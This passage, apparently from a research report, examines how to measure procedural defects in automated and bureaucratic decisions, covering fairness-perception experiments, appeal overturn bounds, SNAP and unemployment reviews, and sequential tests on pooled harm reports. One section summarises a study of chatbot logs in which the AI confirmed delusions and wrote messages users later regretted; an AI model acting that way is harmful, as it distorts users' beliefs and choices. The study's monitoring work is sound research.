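*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) reports an online experiment in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. This effect was larger than the effect of describing the algorithm as very biased against particular demographic groups.

Suppose 80% of the claimants an agency accepts call its process fair, but only 40% of those it refuses say the same. If the agency accepts half of all claims, 60% of claimants overall will call the process fair. If it accepts 80% of claims, that figure rises to 72%, even if the agency's letters stay the same. An investigator can avoid this problem by comparing refused claimants only with other refused claimants.

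*An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996), a review of 45 studies cited by MacCoun, found that people typically care more about fair procedure when the outcome is bad. Refused claimants may therefore object to a bad letter that approved claimants don't mind, and a survey that combines their answers could hide the problem.

In some field studies, a fair process seems to matter more to people than winning. Among litigants in federal arbitration programmes in nine states, the perceived fairness of the hearing was a better predictor of whether they accepted the award than the size of the award was (0.47 against 0.20 on a standardised scale). MacCoun warns against using such figures to rank the two factors, because they depend on how well researchers measured each factor and how much it varied. People's answers also depend on when they are asked. In one study, people preferred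 whichever procedure seemed likely to get them the best result before they received a decision, but afterwards they judged the procedure by how well they had been treated.

### Explanations and control

In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) had 71 people, in 23 groups, use an algorithm to divide snacks and drinks that they could keep, so the decisions had small but real consequences. Participants rated the fairness of the result when they first saw it, after an explanation, and after a chance to change it. The explanation described the algorithm's rules and showed a table of what everyone had asked for and received.

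Explanations had mixed effects. Some people felt sorry for a neighbour who got an unpopular snack until the table showed that he had wanted it. Others were content with their own share but became less satisfied when they saw that someone else had done much worse. Their lower ratings were a sign that the explanation had worked, because it had revealed a real inequality. An agency that replaced its numerical codes with honest explanations might see its satisfaction scores fall for the same reason.

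The explanation also led about a dozen participants to blame any unfairness on the preferences people had entered rather than on the algorithm. One said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault".

Only 22% of the groups changed the allocation when they had the chance, but all of them then considered the algorithm's allocation fair. Many participants had looked for a better division and failed to find one, which is a good reason to accept the original. But every group went through the stages in the same order, and the last stage included a discussion, so the experiment can't separate the effect of control from the effect of discussion. Low use of a safeguard is also ambiguous. If few claimants win appeals, the agency may have made few mistakes, or nobody may be reading the appeals properly.

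### Appeals and human decision-makers

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested appeals in a large online experiment on social media moderation. None of their appeal designs made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, or made people feel more in control. In their written appeals, people objected to the decision itself, but they also objected to the use of automation, the system's inconsistency and the whole aim of moderating content, none of which could have been settled by reconsidering one post.

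Other experiments have produced conflicting results about human involvement. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) found that, in a loan scenario, the ability to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer but human oversight had no detectable effect. The job seekers surveyed by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt cared more about human involvement than about any other procedural feature.

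| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that a job seeker chose it |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 points |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 points |
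| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 points |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

Different methods may explain part of the conflict. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed people two systems side by side, which draws attention to whatever one of them lacks. A real applicant sees one system and may never think about the missing appeal. Participants in the study also chose between human decision-makers and an AI that decides alone, which is a bigger difference than adding someone to oversee an algorithm.

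The table is a poor guide to how well each feature protects applicants. Job seekers valued the second arrangement almost as much as the first, although in the second the human never sees the applicants the AI screens out. They valued the bias audit least, but an audit could protect thousands of people who would never know they needed it.

Public attitudes to AI in government also depend on what people know. A German experiment cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) found that people considered decisions by AI alone illegitimate, but were more accepting when AI supported a human official. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) compared scenarios in which officials worked alone or with AI. When the description presented AI favourably, people trusted the government more but felt they had less control. When it drew attention to the risks of delegating to AI, they trusted the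 government less than when officials worked alone. An agency could therefore raise its trust score by telling people less about the risks, and a single question about "fairness" could conceal opposite changes in trust and control.

### From noticing a problem to challenging it

In experiments, people judge a process that the researcher has put in front of them, whereas in surveys of legal need they report what happened in their own lives. Hazel Genn's *Paths to Justice* (1999), a study of England and Wales, established the usual survey method of asking about everyday problems such as debts, faulty goods or refused benefits without calling them "legal", because people seldom use the word themselves.

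Rebecca Sandefur's *Accessing Justice in the Contemporary USA* (2014) used a similar approach in a middle-sized American city. Two-thirds of adults had experienced at least one such problem in the previous 18 months. They described only 9% of the problems as legal, and more than half as bad luck, part of life or part of God's plan. They did nothing about 16% and dealt with nearly half on their own. They took only 22% to anyone outside their family and friends, such as a social worker, city agency or lawyer.

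The World Justice Project, a research organisation, found a similar pattern in 101 countries. Its *Global Insights on Access to Justice* (2019) reports that about half of respondents had faced a legal problem in the past two years. Of those who had, 29% sought any advice, and 17% took the problem to a court, official or other third party. Counting only the problems that reached a third party would therefore miss about five out of six.

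Even these surveys cover only problems that people have noticed. The cleaner would probably mention her refusal, since she believed she was entitled to the benefit, but the driver might not if he assumed the agency was right. The bank's customer with halting English would have nothing to mention. The 17% is a share of the problems people could remember and describe, so the share of hidden defects that reaches anyone is presumably even lower.

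### Satisfaction and felt disrespect

A courteous process can satisfy people even when it gives them nothing else. MacCoun tells of a judge whose settlement talks were in trouble because the plaintiff, who was absent, wanted her day in court, although the lawyers had already agreed on the terms. The judge put on his robe, called her into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then accepted the settlement. MacCoun also recalls an insurance executive who asked how to make meetings with customers more formal so that fewer would contest their claims.

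AI could make this sort of treatment very cheap to provide. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes an experiment with 181 people in which an interactive display showed other participants' experiences alongside predicted support for different policies. Using the display made decisions seem more legitimate, even though every participant faced decisions that went against their preferences. The display was meant to help people understand why others disagreed, which is a good reason to accept losing a vote. But a benefits agency could use a sympathetic chatbot to get people with valid appeals to accept its decisions, and its satisfaction scores would improve while more of those people lost money.

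Some scholars call this danger "false consciousness", a Marxist term for people's mistaken acceptance of an unfair system. The term is too dismissive of the plaintiff in the empty courtroom. She had said she wanted to be heard, and the judge heard her. Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment suggests that people place some value on being heard even when it is too late to change the decision, so a researcher who ignored her satisfaction would be ignoring something she cared about.

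The same reasoning supports asking people whether they felt disrespected. Humiliation is itself a setback, and reviewing the agency's files wouldn't reveal it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* similarly argues that an institution's legitimacy depends on whether the people subject to its power believe that power is rightful, so good performance can't establish it. On the dignity view, the driver is harmed even without feeling distress, and any distress is an additional harm.

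Investigators should therefore record feelings separately from defects. A claimant who gets a clear, courteous and correct refusal may still feel insulted, and that distress is real, even though the agency provided every safeguard. Conversely, if the agency excluded letters whose recipients were content from its count of 5,000 defective letters, it could lower the count by writing more politely.

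Surveys can also test whether a safeguard works in practice. An auditor may pass a letter because it mentions the right to appeal, even if the sentence is on the fourth page and few claimants would understand it. An investigator could ask refused claimants whether they can challenge the decision, how and by what date, as well as whether they were treated fairly, then compare their answers with the letters. If most people whose letters passed can't answer, the agency has more than 5,000 defective letters.

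## Appeal records, case-file reviews and usage logs

Surveys cover only what people noticed and remember. An agency's files record what it did to everyone, including claimants who never suspected a problem. Appeal records are usually the easiest to find, but the share of appeals that succeed is not a reliable estimate of the share of decisions that were wrong.

### What an overturn rate can reveal

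Suppose an agency refuses 100 people. Ten of them appeal and eight win, so the overturn rate is 80%. Nobody knows what would have happened to the other 90. If they would all have lost, appeals by everyone would have reversed eight refusals. If they would all have won, the total would have been 98. With N refusals, A appeals and R reversals,

R / N ≤ share of refusals that an appeal would reverse ≤ (R + N − A) / N.

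The distance between the limits is (N − A) / N, the share of people who didn't appeal. If only one of the ten appeals had succeeded, the range would have been 1 to 91, which is just as wide. The overturn rate moves the range up or down a little, but narrowing it requires more appeals, other evidence or an assumption about the people who didn't appeal.

| What is known or assumed about the 90 who did not appeal | Refusals out of 100 that an appeal would reverse |
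|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 to 98 |
| They would win no more often than those who appealed | 8 to 80 |
| They would win exactly as often | 80 |
| They would win at least as often | 80 to 98 |
| A review of a random sample suggests that a third would win | About 38 |

The second row is reasonable if people can judge their own chances, because a hopeless appeal isn't worth the trouble. It is much less reasonable for the invented benefits agency, where the cleaner had a winning case but didn't know she could appeal. If defective letters go mostly to people with complicated claims, who are also the most likely to be wrongly refused, the fourth row could be more accurate.

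As in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong, so the bounds cover only what an appeal would decide. They also leave out the driver's complaint, because his case counts as a refusal that an appeal would uphold, whatever his letter contained.

### Refusals of medical treatment

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans for people covered by Medicare, the American public insurance for older and disabled people. Almost all members need prior authorisation for some treatments, so the insurer must agree in advance to pay. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses the figures that insurers reported to the government. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the figures don't separate refusals that involved AI from those that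 didn't.

In 2024 the insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed ones, or roughly 380,000. The lower limit is therefore about 9% of all refusals (0.115 × 0.807). Adding the 88.5% that nobody appealed gives an upper limit of about 98%. If the people who didn't appeal had weaker cases on average, the upper limit falls to 81%, but the two limits are still almost three million refusals apart.

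| Insurer or programme | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals that an appeal would reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 1% to 99% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% to 95% |

Appeals succeeded nearly three times as often in Medicare Advantage as in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. But the ranges in the last column overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from these figures which programme wrongly refused more people. The programmes also require authorisation for quite different treatments.

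KFF notes that a reversal may mean the insurer was wrong to refuse, or that the doctor left out a document and supplied it later. Either way, the patient waited longer. If the insurer never said which document was missing, the refusal had a procedural defect even though it was correct on the evidence in the file.

The design of an appeal system affects its overturn rate too. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Medicare Advantage is the only one of these three markets where a rejected appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers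 to look harder at the first appeal. A high overturn rate may therefore be partly a sign of a good appeals process.

The fall from 80.7% to 67% is not good evidence of a change between 2024 and 2025, because the newer figure covers only non-urgent requests at six insurers and the older one covers the whole market. We also can't calculate bounds for 2025 from the new disclosures. The rules require insurers to publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so an insurer can report reversing 0% of appeals without disclosing whether it received any.

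### Appeals against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act creates more of the records needed for such a calculation. When a platform removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account, it must normally send the user a statement of reasons that discloses any use of automation. All but the smallest platforms also send copies to a public database. Users have at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform must not decide these complaints by automation alone. Users can then go to a certified out-of-court dispute body, whose decisions don't bind the platform.

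According to the European Commission, users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed roughly 30% of them. The public database holds billions of statements, so the great majority of decisions went unchallenged and the bounds would run from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. The right denominator is also unclear, because many of the statements concern shopping listings and advertisements rather than what users would consider posts. If a platform makes a post less visible without sending a statement, the decision appears in neither total.

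Few disputes reach the outside bodies. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, reported in 2025 that it had overturned the platform in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions. Many of these were default decisions, made in the user's favour because the platform hadn't supplied the disputed content. A default decision is good evidence that the platform failed to take part in the appeal, which is itself a procedural defect, but it gives no evidence about whether the post broke the rules.

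### Reading a random sample of files

An investigator who draws refusals at random and reads the files doesn't have to rely on who complained, because the driver's file is as likely to be drawn as the cleaner's. The investigator can then replace assumptions about people who didn't appeal with an estimate, and can test the letters at the same time.

Hospitals provide the clearest comparison between file review and voluntary reports. In a 2011 study, David Classen and colleagues compared three methods of finding injuries caused by medical care, using the records of 795 patients in three American hospitals. One method was the Global Trigger Tool, in which reviewers look through patients' records for "triggers", such as an order for a drug that reverses an overdose, and read the record closely when they find one.

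| Method | Adverse events found |
|---|---|
| Trigger-based review of patient records | 354 |
| Automated screening of hospital discharge data | 35 |
| Voluntary reports | 4 |
| Total | 393 |

Voluntary reports by hospital staff captured about 1% of the events, although staff could often see the injury and knew where to report it. There is little reason to expect benefit claimants to report a larger share of defective letters. But the 1% is not a reliable estimate of reporting rates in other settings, because it comes from three hospitals and the events were physical injuries, some of them unavoidable with good care.

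A benefits agency could also use triggers, such as a refusal followed within weeks by a successful new claim, or a claimant who rang five times after getting a letter. These would help reviewers find problems in a file. The agency shouldn't use them to choose which files to sample, because a rate calculated only from suspicious files would be far too high.

### Scoring refusals of food aid

The United States already runs a review of this kind for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), its main food-aid programme. The Case and Procedural Error Rate (CAPER) covers households that a state turned down or cut off. It is separate from the better-known SNAP error rate, which concerns payments that were too high or too low.

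Federal regulations (eCFR, *Sampling*) require each state to make a monthly list of its decisions to deny, suspend or terminate benefits and to draw a probability sample from it, in which every decision has a known chance of selection. A state that makes 5,000 or more such decisions a month must normally review at least 800 a year. It may review 680 if it agrees not to dispute the results on the grounds that the sample was too small. The minimum for the smallest states is 150. If the true error rate is 44%, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points for a sample of 800 and about four points for a sample of 150.

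Reviewers then read the file to see whether it supports the reason the state gave the household. Under eCFR's *Review of negative cases*, they must report procedural problems "regardless of the validity of the decision". The driver's letter would therefore count as an error in this system even though the refusal was correct.

USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* explains that a case counts once if it has any fault in the decision, the procedures, the notice or the timing. In fiscal 2023, 44.5% of cases had at least one. The published breakdown includes these faults, which can overlap:

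| Fault | Share in fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|
| The decision was inaccurate | 17% |
| The notice was inaccurate | 18% |
| The notice was not specific, clear or understandable | 15% |
| The notice lacked required wording | 4% |
| The state sent no notice | 7% |
| The state acted late | 13% |

Reviewers found the decision accurate in 81% of cases, so at most 19% had a wrong or unverifiable decision. Subtracting 19 from 44.5 shows that in at least 25.5% of all cases, the state reached an accurate decision but made a procedural error. This is the nearest thing to an official count of people in the driver's position. In this programme they outnumber the people who received a wrong decision.

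Most of the errors in the 2023 breakdown were not wrong decisions. FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger group, is therefore mistaken when it describes states with overall rates above 50% as having wrongfully denied or cut off more than half of eligible applicants and participants. Even the 17% may overstate how many eligible households lost benefits. Reviewers mark a decision as invalid if they can't confirm the particular reason the state gave, and the household might have been ineligible for some other reason.

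The national rate was 43.81% in fiscal 2024, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). State rates ranged from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The national rate had been 23% in 2016. The totals alone don't show whether the rate rose because states got worse at handling refusals, reviewers got stricter, or both.

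Missouri's rate in 2024 was 22.22%, about half the national figure, despite the congested phone lines in *Holmes v. Knodell*. The way reviewers classify such cases may explain the low rate. FRAC points out that when an applicant can't reach a caseworker for the required interview, the file records a failure to complete it and the denial counts as proper. The sample also leaves out people who withdrew their applications and those whose benefits expired at the end of the approved period. A household that gave up on a difficult renewal form might fall into that last group.

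States have much stronger reasons to reduce payment errors than procedural ones. From October 2027, most states will have to pay between 5% and 15% of SNAP benefit costs if their payment error rate is 6% or higher, according to *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum 2026), a report for a research group that opposes the change. Wrongly refusing an eligible household doesn't raise that rate and carries no comparable penalty. A state that refused every applicant would make no payment errors. Bergh and Rosenbaum report that some states have already made SNAP harder to obtain to reduce errors. Counting procedural defects does little for applicants if officials lose money only for payment errors.

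### Scoring decisions on unemployment benefits

The US Department of Labor reviews process and outcome separately. Its process review covers "nonmonetary determinations", which decide whether something other than past earnings disqualifies a worker from unemployment benefits. Some concern how the worker left their job, such as whether they resigned (separation issues). Others concern matters such as whether the worker is available for work (nonseparation issues).

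The Department of Labor's *Benefits Timeliness and Quality (BTQ) Review System* sets quarterly samples of 50 decisions of each of two types in states that made at least 100,000 such decisions in the previous year, and 30 of each type in smaller states. A large state therefore reviews 400 decisions a year. Under the department's *ET Handbook 301* (2012), reviewers score each decision from the fact-finding to the written determination. A decision must score 95 or 100 points out of 100 to pass, and 75% of the decisions reviewed must pass.

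An older version of the instructions, the Department of Labor's *Conducting the Review*, describes six elements worth up to 50 points each. The score on one element can affect others. For example, if an official never obtained the worker's side, it would make little sense to award full marks for applying the law to the facts. This is sensible because, if the scores were simply averaged, a well-written letter could make up for a missing investigation.

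The pass marks are strict for an individual decision but lenient for a state. At the invented agency, exactly 75% of refusal letters (15,000 of 20,000) mention the right to appeal. If leaving it out were the only fault and were enough to fail a decision, the agency would just meet the standard while sending 5,000 defective letters a year.

*Workers Denied* (2025), a report by the American workers' rights group NELP, describes a different programme, which checks outcomes. The Department of Labor samples each state's denied claims every week to find out whether the denials were accurate. It reviews at least 150 a year in each of three categories: monetary, separation and nonseparation.

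Because the two programmes keep their samples separate, most of the decisions that reviewers score for process never have their outcomes checked. The programmes therefore can't directly measure how often a badly handled claim also ends in a wrong denial. The food-aid review can, because its reviewers assess both process and outcome in the same file. An agency that wanted figures for both kinds of case, the cleaner's and the driver's, would do better to copy that design.

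### Looking for harm in chatbot logs

A chatbot conversation has no decision letter and usually no appeal, but the company has a record of it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published attempt to find subtle harms in such records, and analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025.

The researchers looked for what they call situational disempowerment. A conversation disempowers someone if it leaves them with false beliefs about reality, value judgements that aren't really theirs, or actions that conflict with their own values. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for these effects. Signs of it included a chatbot confirming a delusion and a user handing over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the chatbot.

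A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely, including the user's vulnerability and dependence on the chatbot. The software then grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading people's chats.

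| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe user vulnerability | About 0.3% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

The potential for distorted value judgements and actions was rarer than for distorted beliefs, but each still reached a severe level in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. In some conversations, users sent romantic messages that Claude had written in full, then regretted it and made remarks such as "it wasn't me".

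Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. However, they expect rates to differ between chatbots because the models and users differ.

These figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that standard counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. The first filter also lost about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. False alarms matter even more for rare events. If the system flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these false alarms would make up about two-thirds of a 0.076% rate. The researchers warn against treating the results as precise estimates.

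The rates for actual harm, by contrast, are probably too low, because the researchers could detect harm only when a user mentioned it in the same conversation. They would miss somebody who sent a message, regretted it and never told Claude.

The reported rise over time doesn't come from the 1.5 million conversations, although Gomez and colleagues mention both in the same sentence. Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations long enough for such a comparison, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change of subject can't fully explain the rise. But the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing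 to discuss personal troubles. The rise is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish that Claude became more harmful.

The ratings also suggest that complaints are a poor way to find these harms. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. They did so even when there were signs that they had adopted a distorted belief, presumably because they still believed it. Approval fell below average only when there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements, and those signs often included regret. A company that looked for problems only among its thumbs-down ratings would miss most of the people with distorted beliefs.

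Disempowerment overlaps with unexplained steering but differs from it. Most of these users asked for the chatbot's verdict or script, and the researchers accept that deferring to someone else can be harmless. A company that secretly favoured its sponsors might produce conversations that looked healthy on this scale. The study is more useful for showing that a company can search all its conversations for a subtle harm, with a known denominator, before anybody complains. Other companies' figures can't yet be added to Anthropic's. Gomez and colleagues note that OpenAI's estimate of users with psychological risk factors covers an overlapping but different set of problems.

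### Reviewers, missing files and privacy

Reviewers from inside an organisation may share its idea of what is normal. An official who has sent the same letter for ten years may not see anything wrong with it. The unemployment reviews have some protection against this. The second reviewer scores each case without knowing the first one's scores, and a third settles disagreements. According to the Department of Labor, at least one quarterly review each year must use a team with one expert from the state, one from another state and one from the federal government.

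Outside reviewers help only if the rules let them record the problems they see. Three independent experts would still have to approve the Missouri denials if, under their instructions, a missed interview was a valid reason for denial whatever caused it. Agreement between reviewers shows that they apply the criteria consistently, but doesn't show whether the criteria are sound. Someone from outside the programme, perhaps a claimants' adviser, should therefore help write the checklist.

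Anthropic's study has a similar weakness because one Claude model judged conversations with other Claude models. The researchers compared its ratings with human ratings and published their instructions so that other companies could repeat the work. Outsiders can reuse the instructions but can't check the original results without access to the conversations.

Missing records can also bias a review. In the food-aid system, a reviewer who can't find a file after reasonable efforts marks the case "not completed" (eCFR). If an agency's records are chaotic, its worst cases might drop out of the review this way. The method used to bound the appeals figures also works here. Suppose reviewers can't find 10% of the sampled files, and 40% of the rest contain a defect. The true share of files with a defect is then between 36%, if none of the missing files had one, and 46%, if they all did. Publishing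 that range would give the agency a reason to keep better records.

Some defects never produce a file. The Department of Labor's *Benefits Timeliness and Quality (BTQ) Review System* (2017) states that its process reviews rely solely on existing records and do not survey individuals, so they miss workers who gave up before making a claim. The sample for checking the quality of appeals also leaves out withdrawn and dismissed appeals and any decision made without a hearing. It therefore misses appellants who withdrew because nobody explained the process, a defect that a quality review should catch. Phone records showing how many callers hung up would help fill this gap.

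More complete logs improve counts but put more private information at risk. Because of privacy restrictions, Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately and couldn't follow a person who came back a week later to describe what had happened. A bank that wanted to check its chatbot for unequal access would need to know which customers had trouble writing in English, and perhaps their race or nationality. Many customers would not want the bank to record this information.

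The conflict is much milder for letters. The agency could log the template and date of each refusal letter, without names or financial details. If somebody later noticed that one template omitted the right to appeal, the agency could use the log to count the defective letters without opening any claimant's file.

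## Statistical detection of patterns in individual reports

An organisation controls who can search its files, but the people it serves can describe what happened to them. If several hundred customers reported that a bank's chatbot had sent them to a general help page, their pooled reports might show whether it does this more often to people who write less fluent English.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) proposes a way to collect and test such accounts. People who think a particular system, such as a lender's algorithm, has treated them badly can report it to a database set up for that system. After each report, a statistical test checks whether any group is over-represented, meaning that it makes up a larger share of the reports than of the system's users. Catalogues built from news stories can't support this test because they cover many unrelated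 systems with no common population of users.

### A group's share of users and its share of reports

Suppose people who write halting English make up 20% of the chatbot's users and send 35% of the reports about it. Dai and colleagues write a group's share of users as μ⁰ and its share of reports as μ, so here

μ / μ⁰ = 0.35 / 0.20 = 1.75.

The test flags a group when there is strong evidence that this figure exceeds a chosen level, β.

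A group may be over-represented because the chatbot fails its members more often, or because they complain more readily. The report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, helps to separate these explanations. It is the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. It differs from the reporting rate because some of the reports may be false. For any group,

share of members who report = ρ(group) × share of members harmed,

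and the same equation holds for all users together. Dividing the group's equation by the one for all users gives

μ / μ⁰ = [ρ(group) / ρ(all)] × relative risk,

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. The left side is μ / μ⁰ because a group with 20% of the users and 35% of the reports sends 1.75 times as many reports per person as the average.

If the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, and μ / μ⁰ is at least β, it follows that

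relative risk ≥ β / b.

Dai and colleagues take β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, so β/b = 1.4. On those assumptions, the chatbot harms customers with halting English at least 40% more often than the average customer.

b can't be estimated from the reports alone, so someone has to assume a value. If these customers complain 1.75 times as readily as average, the chatbot may be treating them no worse than anyone else. A group that complains less readily than average won't cause this kind of false alarm, but the test may never flag it, however badly the system treats it.

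Dai and colleagues also derive a bound on the actual rate of harm. Suppose β is 1.5, harmed members of the group report at twice the average rate for all users, and unharmed members report at exactly the average rate. The system must then have harmed at least half the group:

(1.5 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 50%.

This result depends heavily on the assumed reporting rate of harmed members. Most users of most systems have nothing to report, so people with a real grievance probably report at far more than twice the average rate. If they report at 20 times the average, the bound falls below 3%.

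### Checking the evidence after every report

An ordinary significance test assumes that the researcher fixed the sample size in advance. Someone who repeats it after every report and stops at the first significant result will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which allow continual checking, and favour a version that resembles a series of bets.

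Imagine that the database's administrator starts with $1 and bets, before each report arrives, that it will come from the group. The odds are fair if the group's share of reports is exactly βμ⁰, which is 35% for the bank when β is 1.75. They are unfavourable if its share is lower. If λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, each report multiplies the administrator's money by

1 + λ(1 − βμ⁰) if it comes from the group, and 1 − λβμ⁰ if it doesn't.

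With λ = 0.5, $1 becomes either $1.325 or $0.825. If the group really sends 35% of the reports, the average result is 0.35 × 1.325 + 0.65 × 0.825 = $1, so the administrator can't expect to gain. The test's running statistic, ω, is the logarithm of the money:

ω(new) = ω(old) + ln(1 + λ(x − βμ⁰)),

where x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise. An algorithm adjusts λ as evidence accumulates, but it may use only earlier reports, since a gambler who could see the result first would always win.

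The administrator may look at any time because of a theorem called Ville's inequality. It implies that someone who starts with $1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1% chance of ever holding $100. Reaching $100 is therefore good evidence that the game was favourable, which means that the group's share of reports is above 35%.

Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely. If ten groups each have a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one could be as high as 10%. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm, α, among the groups. The threshold for ω becomes ln(number of groups / α), so with ten groups and α = 10%, the administrator needs $100 from the bets on one group. If that group sends half of the reports, bets with λ = 0.5 typically take about 100 reports to reach that amount. Testing 100 groups raises the target to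 $1,000, but reaching it takes only about 155 reports because the winnings compound.

Dai and colleagues also try a simpler test, which counts the group's reports and flags it when the count after t reports exceeds

tβμ⁰ + C√[2.07t × ln(number of groups × (2 + log₂ t)² / α)].

The first term is the most the group should send on average, and the second is a margin for chance. Setting C to ½ gives a strict version whose guarantee holds for any number of reports. A smaller C gives a faster version whose guarantee is only approximate until there are many reports.

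If a system harms two groups to the same extent, all three tests will usually take longer to raise an alarm for the smaller one.

### Heart inflammation after vaccination

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on real reports from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), an American database that takes voluntary reports from patients and mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. Doctors now know that COVID-19 vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, in young men. The researchers replayed the myocarditis reports from 2021 in the order they arrived, testing 29 groups defined by age and sex. They chose β = 2, assuming that no group sends false reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. Under that assumption, any group above this level must include some real cases.

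| Test | Men aged 18–29, β = 2 | Men aged 18–29, β = 3 | Boys aged 12–17, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting-style | 61 reports (23 March) | 80 (5 April) | 241 (8 May) |
| Counting, faster version | 34 (22 February) | 70 (30 March) | 256 (10 May) |
| Counting, strict version | 69 (28 March) | 111 (20 April) | 530 (30 May) |

The betting-style test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports. The result didn't depend much on the order of the reports, since the test flagged a group within 100 reports in about 80 of 100 random reorderings. The studies that first established the pattern used far more data.

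However, the researchers knew which symptom to look for. They selected reports that mentioned myocarditis, and they suggest that an administrator in 2021 could have learned to do this from doctors' published case studies. Doctors can also diagnose myocarditis and have a duty to report it, whereas nobody has a similar duty to report a useless refusal letter.

### Refused mortgages

The second trial is closer to an algorithmic decision, but its reports are simulated. In 2021 journalists analyzed 2019 data on American mortgage applications and found racial disparities in approvals that persisted after accounting for applicants' finances. Dai and colleagues used the same data, limited to three large lenders and about 183,000 applicants. They counted applicants as harmed if a lender refused them despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They then tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age under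 three assumptions about which refused applicants would report.

| Who reports | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of those with healthy debt ratios, falling to 10% of those with the worst | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| 10% of those with healthy debt ratios, rising to 90% of those with the worst | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

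For the betting-style test, the figures are averages over 100 random orders. Even when most reports came from people who didn't meet the definition of harm, the groups the test flagged did face a higher risk. This result is better than the theory guarantees, because setting β at 1.2 ensures a relative risk of 1.2 only if no group has an above-average report-to-incidence ratio. In these simulations, the highest group ratio was between 1.4 and 2.7 times the average.

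This success may not carry over to other data. When β was 1.6 and most of the people reporting were unharmed, the faster counting test flagged groups whose true risk was on average only 5% above normal. The simulated applicants were also very willing to report. If only 1% of refused applicants reported, collecting 638 reports would take about 64,000 refusals.

Raising β protects better against uneven reporting, but in the first row of the table it increased the number of reports needed about 26-fold. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which doesn't invalidate their test. An early alarm at a low β is a reason to investigate but would be weak evidence in a lawsuit.

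### From reports to action

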